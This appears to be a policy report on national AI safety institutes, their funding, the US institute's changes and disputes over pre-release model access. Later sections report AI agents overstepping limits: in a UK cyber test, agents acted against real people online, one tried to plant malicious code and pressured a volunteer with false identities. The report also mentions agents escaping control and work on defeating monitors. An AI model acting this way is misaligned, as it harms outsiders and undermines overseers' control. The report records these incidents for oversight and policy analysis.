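Suppose the UK institute found that an unreleased model could carry out a serious cyber-attack, and asked Japan to repeat the test within a week. The Japanese secretariat would first have to find a laboratory with suitable staff, then decide who could see the model and whose security rules applied. The developer might well release the model before the test began. An office without testers or access to laboratories could not repeat the test and could only pass on the UK's findings.

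A coordinator's advantage is its reach. The Japanese secretariat can use its ministries and working groups to consult hospitals, robot makers, the police and specialists in the Japanese language, a wider range than a self-contained team of 30 could reach.

The Japanese government has decided that its AI safety institute needs more staff. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, as in Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap is slower, with 60 staff in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by 2028. The office asked ministries to lend 13 officials, only one of whom would work with institutes abroad.

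Hiring specialists may be harder, because civil service pay rules limit what the institute can offer. Still, it has begun to reorganise, going from six teams in March 2026 to three in July, one of them for evaluation and research, according to a J-AISI presentation (2026). In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing information and developing tests. The Cabinet Office hopes to evaluate new models from companies with such agreements once the institute has somewhere to run the tests.

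France started with stronger laboratories. Its institute, INESIA, brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and the national testing laboratory LNE. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems and over 15 years in the field. INESIA could therefore have professional evaluators repeat a test. But much of their experience is with older language, image and robotics systems, which would not fully prepare them to test a frontier model.

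Canada's institute opened in November 2024 and supports work at research organisations such as the National Research Council. In July 2025, the Canadian and UK institutes announced the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human values. The Japanese Cabinet Office puts the fund at about ¥3 billion. By funding research, a country can contribute to joint work without a large testing team of its own. India also chose a central hub, with universities and other partners doing the research, and it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

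### Research centres in Singapore and South Korea

Singapore's AI safety institute grew out of a programme to make digital technology more trustworthy. Two government agencies committed S$50 million to the programme over five years in 2022, according to The Edge Singapore. The programme included the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government designated as its safety institute in 2024. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts the institute's budget at around A$11 million a year. That is close to one year's share of the original five-year commitment, so the designation may have brought little extra funding.

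Singapore has still been one of the more productive members of the Network. It published the detailed reports on the second and third joint testing exercises, which compared how models behaved in different languages and as agents. It also runs a recurring red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. The Japanese institute brought private security companies to the January 2026 round.

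South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a publicly funded laboratory. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and the law took effect in January 2026. The Act includes an article on the institute (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). This protects the institute's function more than its British equivalent's, because a Korean government that wanted no safety institute would have to change or work around the law. The Act may not protect the present organisation, however, because the science minister can designate another one.

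Research centres can publish freely, employ students and work with foreign universities without much diplomacy. They are well placed to compare methods on models that are already public, but secret work is harder for them. A foreign government would probably hesitate to send a university the details of a test for biological weapons, and researchers cannot commit their own government to act on a result. Researchers may also need to publish to advance their careers, even when it would be safest to keep a finding secret.

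### The European Union's enforcement office

The EU AI Office has an AI safety unit and represents the EU in the Network, but it also enforces the AI Act. According to J-AISI, the European Commission combines its legal work with promoting the use of AI, so the office has to both encourage and regulate the industry.

The office's size is uncertain. A J-AISI report puts its staff at about 60, but that may cover only part of the office. The same report also gives about 60 for the US institute, while a week later the Japanese Cabinet Office used a 2024 figure of about 30 for it. These figures are too rough to rank the bodies, except that Britain's institute, with about 200 staff in all, is by far the largest.

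The office can contribute to joint work through its legal right to information that other institutes have to request. Its conclusions also matter to any developer that wants to sell in Europe. It must be able to defend its tests if a company challenges them, which should make its methods well documented and useful to partners.

Enforcement powers make it harder to share results. A developer that voluntarily gives the UK institute access to a model may object if the findings could reach an office that can fine it. The AI Office may also have to keep evidence from an open case confidential, even from friendly governments. Araujo and colleagues asked in 2024 how information would flow between a research institute and one housed within a regulator. Sharing methods instead of results avoids most of the problem, because a task design or a scoring rule doesn't reveal anything about a particular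 company.

### Does a smaller country need its own institute?

The budget for Australia's new institute prompted a public argument over how much a smaller country should spend. *AI on a budget*, by Dudley-Nicholson, describes a Senate hearing which was told that the institute would have a fraction of its counterparts' funding. The minister, Tim Ayres, replied that it would have comparable features and could deal with the risks. The ADM+S Centre compared the institute's four-year budget with the around A$460 million for the UK institute in Britain's 2025 spending review, and with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

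Figures like these can support an argument for a bigger institute or for having none. A team of 30 cannot keep up with every frontier model, and if it repeats British tests it will mostly get the same results. Smaller countries might do better to share a regional institute, an option that Araujo and colleagues raised, or to pay for a few of their own experts to work in London.

Defenders of small institutes reply that foreign testers will miss some things. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Swahili, and British testers may have no speakers of those languages and little reason to check. A Japanese care robot or an Australian benefits system can also go wrong in ways that a general test of the underlying model would not reveal. And when a foreign institute discovers something dangerous, it needs to reach someone who understands the finding and can get it to a minister.

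Language is probably the best of these arguments for an institute, but language work doesn't always require one. Japan's language datasets came from an existing research laboratory. The institute contributed by sharing them with other governments, which is useful and takes few resources. A contact point takes even fewer, and Kenya appears to have one without a separate institute. Testing local uses takes more people, though hospitals and regulators can do some of the work if someone shows them how.

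A small body could do all this without trying to match Britain on frontier testing, but it would depend on other countries for its knowledge of the most dangerous capabilities. When the UK institute lost access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026, any government that relied on its results for those models lost its source too. Japan's plan to check models for back doors suggests another limit, because a government may not want to rely on a foreign partner for those checks.

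In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, an Australian MP proposed spending up to A$100 million a year on the institute, about 13 times its present budget. The MP argued largely on commercial grounds, expecting Australia to become a leader in a growing industry. That would be a large bet on an institute that opened only in 2026. A few million dollars a year for language tests, advice to regulators and a seat in the Network is much easier to justify, provided ministers don't mistake this work for an independent check on frontier models.

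## What happened to the United States institute?

The United States has most of the leading frontier developers, but by November 2026 its institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing most of its research.

### From safety institute to CAISI

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. The following month, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 NIST announced the institute's draft guidance for developers on reducing risks, its joint test with the UK institute and the launch of the Network.

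Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its work moved towards security and competition with China. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

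CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American models. Earlier reports described security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

### Three heads in four months

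In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute, then replaced him with Chris Fall within days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in another direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

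Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held the role at the start of November.

The institute was also short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The UK institute puts its budget at £66 million. Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the American figure. This gap is smaller mostly because Transformer included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which brought the US figure for 2026 to about $15 million.

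Transformer also reported that the British had more than three times as many staff, but that the American team had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning models. But nobody in government or industry had to act on the institute's findings. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical details, and his staff seem to have tested the model involved days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that their evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

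### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave much of the work on dangerous hacking abilities to the security agencies. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) described it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He reportedly rejected the draft after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

Much of the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 sets out a procedure for new models:

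1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.
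3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the early release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might not get it until later in the spring.

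All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that the process would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the agencies set the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money and that federal systems holding so much sensitive detail about models could become targets.

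The order does not name CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about which models are covered. There is a reasonable case for giving the NSA this role, because its experts know how real attacks work and some of that knowledge has to stay secret. But the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons but ordinary at hacking would not be covered.

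The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline and were discussing what to do next, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders could not see the terms on which developers were handing over their models.

The White House called developers' participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The sources said in July that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, both companies had chosen the members of their early-access programmes themselves.

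Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask about its policy on limiting access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). The copy posted by the U.S. Senate (2026) is addressed to six officials at the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and three White House offices, which suggests the senators could not tell which of them was in charge.

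### The halt to published reports

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government. Giga Law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that CAISI would lead the evaluations. The same month, the Commerce Department removed details of these agreements from its website without explanation.

In June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed sources cited by the *Wall Street Journal* and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Gizmodo article also described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much of the work the public should see.

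One of the first objections came from within Trump's Republican Party. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Senator Budd argued that published findings helped American developers and researchers build better models and tests, and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA had a role and wanted it to work alongside CAISI.

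Despite the pause, CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published its findings. CAISI (2026) judged the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. The UK institute had also published its estimate, so anyone could see that the two roughly agreed.

Later that month the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and when the testers wrote their summary, the company planned to let people download it by 27 July. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

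Both reports covered Chinese models, which may be why they were published. They revealed no American company's secrets, and their results supported the administration's case against Chinese technology. But in August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own plan.

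### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, chief executives of AI companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised, in effect, to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". AI agents had recently escaped their makers' control in several reported incidents, so the public had reason to want more than a promise. More than a month later, the administration still had not said how it would monitor compliance.

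Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of the four works for the Commerce Department. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

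At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology, so the deadline is 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the members also commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which is a wider scope than that of the June order. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

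Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around their models' safeguards. The task force's leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They had already dealt with a first case, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test.

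The government's written guidance was milder. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued the day after the meeting, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include telling the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If an outsider tricks the agent into doing harm, that does not count as the agent's own uninstructed action.

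A shared definition of an incident should help, since a reporting system is of little use if each company uses its own. But neither the accord nor the guidance creates a legal penalty for companies that fail to report. The administration has other leverage, such as restricting a company's models, as it had already done with two of Anthropic's.

### A third name and an informal boss

The October guidance also used the institute's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. By 30 September NIST had also retitled its general AI web page to match. The new name therefore reveals little about the institute's own work, unlike the 2025 change,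 which came with a new mission.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had gained more direct influence over the institute. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Formally, the institute was still part of the Commerce Department, with Raman as its acting head.

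### Lost independence or more influence?

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the industry. The informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, because outsiders cannot tell which findings the White House sees first. If a law or published agreement set out the institute's duties, outsiders could see who may overrule its experts and ask for the reasons.

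Other people thought that being closer to the President could make the institute more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Its old position had not served it well. In the dispute over Anthropic's models, the decision came from people the President listened to, and few of the institute's staff had that influence.

The British experience gives this view some support. The UK institute publishes a great deal despite its direct access to the Prime Minister, so closeness to the head of government doesn't have to stop a safety institute from publishing. But it also had a much larger budget and long-serving leaders with standing of their own. An acting head who also runs another agency is less able to insist on publishing unwelcome findings.

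The loss of openness is the best-supported of these claims, because the institute no longer publishes the reports it used to. The evidence on independence is weaker. The removal of Burns and the order to stop publishing show political control over the institute's staff and output, but nobody has shown that an official changed a test result. As for influence, the institute did co-write the October guidance with the NSA and CISA, and Transformer reported in July that it was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards for AI models. The institute had received no extra money by November.

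Congress could supply the money. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House Science Committee in June, would write the institute into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. That would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget. A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the institute out of NIST and have it license independent auditors of AI models. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July and were trying to pass parts of it separately. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

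A law would probably do more for the institute's independence than a bigger budget. Unlike the Korean institute, the American one has no Act protecting its function, so an administration can reassign its work without asking Congress.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

Under the June order, the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outsider has the access needed to notice a mistake. Even a well-funded institute would not solve this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two remedies that would leave the classified process in place.

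One proposal is for the Defense Department to appoint some federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and experience of working with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Security-cleared officials would still make the final decision.

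The order sets no criteria for trusted partners. Under the other proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish a list of qualifications based on what a partner does. A hospital network or water company could then tell whether it was eligible, and a rejected applicant could point to the qualifications it met.

The assessors would be more independent of the industry than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres and would choose among them, so the assessors might hesitate to tell the NSA director that a benchmark was poor. An extra assessor would also take up time in a review that lasts at most 30 days. The Federation expects the cost to be manageable because the contracts already exist. Published criteria would cost less and could come sooner, since they require no access to the models and reveal nothing about the tests.

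### What other countries lose

American officials can give a classified result only to people with the right clearance, under an agreement with the recipient's government. That might work for Britain, but it would be much harder for the research centres in Singapore and South Korea. A country with no testers of its own may have nobody cleared to receive the result.

Secret benchmarks cause trouble even between governments that trust each other. A foreign institute that doesn't have the tasks can't repeat the NSA's test or compare its own score with the American one. Suppose British testers found that a model could carry out a serious attack, and the NSA director decided that it was not a covered model. Without the benchmark, the British could not tell whether the two governments disagreed about what the model could do or had only set different thresholds.

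Findings that are merely unpublished are easier to share, because officials can still pass them on privately. But other governments have to know whom to ask, and frequent changes of leadership make that harder. Private sharing also favours close partners, whereas Kenya's officials could read a public report on GLM-5.2 as easily as Britain's could.

The reports that did appear in July were useful, but they covered models that foreign institutes could often download and test themselves. Other countries need American help most with unreleased models from American companies, and the new secrecy applies most strongly to those models.

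Partners may have lost less than this suggests, because the US institute had not been their main source on recent American models. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered and none that CAISI had. CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Even so, other governments were already learning more from Britain than from the United States about what these models could do, which made September's interruption of British access more serious.

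## How do safety institutes get access to models, and who can stop it?

Most safety institutes get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. This voluntary access began with political promises. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley summit that November, a larger group that included Amazon, Meta and Microsoft accepted that governments should help test new models before and after release. These promises did not specify how early the access would come, how long it would last or what testers could do with a model.

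### What the agreements provide

Institutes and developers have worked out the details since then, mostly in private. The UK institute (AISI) extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI says the Microsoft agreement covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. A spokesperson told Axios that the US institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI now reflected updated memoranda of understanding (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Such memoranda are not legally binding, so a developer can stop cooperating without breaking a law.

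The AI Security Institute cannot test every model. It said in 2024 that in its first year it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. The value of its access to a model depends partly on time and computing power. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers may receive a snapshot, which is a saved early version. In November 2025 the institute published tests of a snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and results like these may not hold exactly for the public version. The institute also found that AI agents solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, so a tester with one week and a small computing allowance could underestimate a strong model.

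Testers usually send their tasks to a model that runs on the developer's computers. The developer keeps the trained parameters and can cut off access at any time. It can also supply a version with some safeguards switched off. Testers need this version to measure what a model could do, because they learn little about its ability from a refusal. They also need a version with the safeguards on, so they can look for ways around them.

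Some developers also share internal information. The agreement with Google DeepMind covers shared data, joint publications, and research on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers (AI Security Institute). In July 2026 the UK institute described its attempts to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. An outsider could not learn much about those systems by questioning a public chatbot.

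In return, developers get skilled people looking for flaws. The institute helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Government testers can also bring secret knowledge that companies lack, and developers that work with the institute can influence the technical practices it recommends.

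These benefits give developers a reason to take part, but they are probably not enough to make a company defy its own government. In June 2026, Anthropic revoked access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a directive from the US Commerce Department. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the limited release the administration had asked for was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), but OpenAI complied. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described the American reviews as "nominally voluntary".

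### What the EU AI Office can demand

Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office can demand documents and information from any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. If these don't show whether the company is complying, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

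| | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The developer's agreement | The AI Act |
| Timing | Before and after release | Generally once the model is on the EU market |
| What it can obtain | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes with safeguards off | Information, access through an interface, and source code |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

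Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act do little for pre-deployment testing, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Office has a strong right to examine models already available in the EU, while the UK institute has only a weak claim to unreleased ones. A developer can also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of the EU.

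### The dispute of September and October 2026

By 9 September 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

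On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham and Trump met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them.

Very little of this is on the record. Anthropic's announcement is public, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to the company's model. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and that the White House did not answer questions from Politico or Bloomberg.

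The rest came from unnamed sources. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Officials in both countries supported the main claim, but neither government had published the request or its terms.

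The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That is a sensible reason for a short delay, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in government software, the government will want to fix them before more people can use the model. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model from an allied government's testers, who might find some of the flaws themselves.

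The official also told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", because the developers were American. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's record. It had taken part in Anthropic's pre-release tests until Mythos 5.1, and in late July it was running Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards off. The official may have meant a policy that began that summer, or one the White House had not applied to Britain before.

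Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the models launched on 22 September and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI's conduct is less clear. On 28 September the institute published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI may have provided Astra before the White House made its request, but the institute was evidently still able to study the company's newest work.

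On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind, and credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, Britain's minister for AI (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). The newspaper listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again, so the restriction may have been wider than Politico's report suggested. Trump's representatives and the two American companies named in September did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

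Narayan's lobbying may have worked, but the only public evidence is one newspaper's account, which suited the British government. It is also possible that the American agencies had finished the reviews they wanted.

The 17 days usually given for the interruption are the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s, not the time the institute went without models. The institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, 32 days before the news of the reversal, and its access may have resumed some days before or after that news.

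### The UK institute's testing incident

On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. AI agents were supposed to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they instead took action on the open internet against real people and organisations (AISI's *Incident Report*). This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

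In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on people being watchful.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, so they had not broken out of their test environment. The developers' cyber safeguards were off, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior.

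The institute had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with older models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had some warning, having reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its test environments had worked out which organisation it was in, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. That agent attacked nobody, but it learned more than the staff intended, despite their precautions.

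Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, told the affected parties and published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It also said it planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The AI Security Institute promised three changes before the riskiest tests resumed. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test and limit it closely. New monitoring would track each evaluation in real time and could block an agent that went beyond its permitted limits. Test designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions, and would check that the intended solution worked. On 1 October the institute announced that it had made these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations.

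Because of the pause, the institute could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 for most of September, even if Anthropic had supplied the model. The American request would still have delayed other work, such as tests of safeguards or of biological knowledge.

### Why a tester's security matters to others

A tester using a model with its safeguards switched off has a more dangerous product than any ordinary customer. An outsider who took over the tester's account could use that model until someone noticed. The tester's files are valuable too, since they may describe how to get past a model's defences or which attacks it can carry out. When an agent misbehaves during a test, the developer's name appears in the news alongside the tester's. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that the safeguards on its general-release models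 had been off, and that open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

A developer's home government has similar worries. It may trust the British state but doubt the security of a particular laboratory, and doubters can cite a public incident. The American official quoted by Politico spoke about securing US systems rather than the institute's conduct, so the incident may not have caused the request. But the incident happened only weeks before the request and involved models from the same two companies.

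Keeping models inside the companies would not remove the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported agents taking unintended actions in their own tests. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. An extra tester adds another place where something can go wrong, but also people who might notice a problem the developer missed.

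The quick disclosure probably helped the institute's reputation with other testers, who could check their own systems for the same faults. But if testers lose access whenever they admit a mistake, they will admit fewer mistakes. Developers and governments could reduce the temptation to hide mistakes by agreeing in advance on what a tester must report, what it must fix and when it will regain access.

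### A legal duty to share

Britain could require developers to give the institute new models before selling them in the country. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute cannot compel anyone and that changing this would take legislation. A legal duty would apply to all developers, including those that are unfriendly or have never signed an agreement. The institute could also publish unwelcome findings with less fear of losing access to the next model.

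A duty attached to British sales would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had offered that model only to American organisations. Parliament could write a wider law covering any developer with an office in Britain, but a company might respond by moving the office.

A duty to provide access could also put a developer under contradictory orders if Britain demanded a model that the US government had told it to withhold. After the Commerce Department's directive in June, it is fairly clear that an American company would obey the US government. Britain's main penalty would be to keep the model off its market. That would hurt British users, and a company might prefer it to a fight with the White House.

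Developers also now share information that a law could not easily specify, such as an engineer's explanation of an odd result over the telephone. If the law compelled access, they might instead have a lawyer send the minimum set of documents, which would be less useful. Parliament could limit this damage by giving enforcement to a separate regulator while the institute remained a technical adviser.

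British ministers have not gone this far. In October Narayan was preparing to argue that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But the amendments the *Telegraph* expected from him would tighten requirements for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power or water, to report AI-related security breaches, and would not oblige AI developers to hand over models.

### An agreement between governments

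Since the White House stopped the access, Britain could ask it to promise not to do so again. The two countries' institutes had made a similar agreement in April 2024, to test models together and share research and model access, but it did not prevent the September request. Both institutes were technical bodies, and the US institute had no authority over the office close to the President that made the request.

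A better agreement would commit the White House and set a timetable. Trump's June order allows the government up to 30 days with a new model before the developer gives it to trusted partners. Britain could ask to count as one of those partners. If the American review began on 1 March, British testers would have the model by 31 March, and a public launch at the end of April would leave them about a month. If the developer released the model to its partners and the public on the same day, British testers would have no time to examine it before launch. Britain would do better to ask for access at the same time as the American agencies, perhaps in return for keeping its early results confidential.

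Any such agreement would depend on the American government's support, because a President could ignore it. The United States could also use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute over trade or AI regulation. Secrecy would hurt other countries, because the institute might have to withhold findings from partners that now rely on it. Britain's agreements with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June cannot replace an American one, since neither country can order an American company to share a model.

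Even so, an agreement would deal with the cause of the September dispute, which a British law would not. Relations between the two institutes also seem to have survived. On 12 October the AI Security Institute named its American counterpart among the technical authorities it had worked with.

### Work that needs no early access

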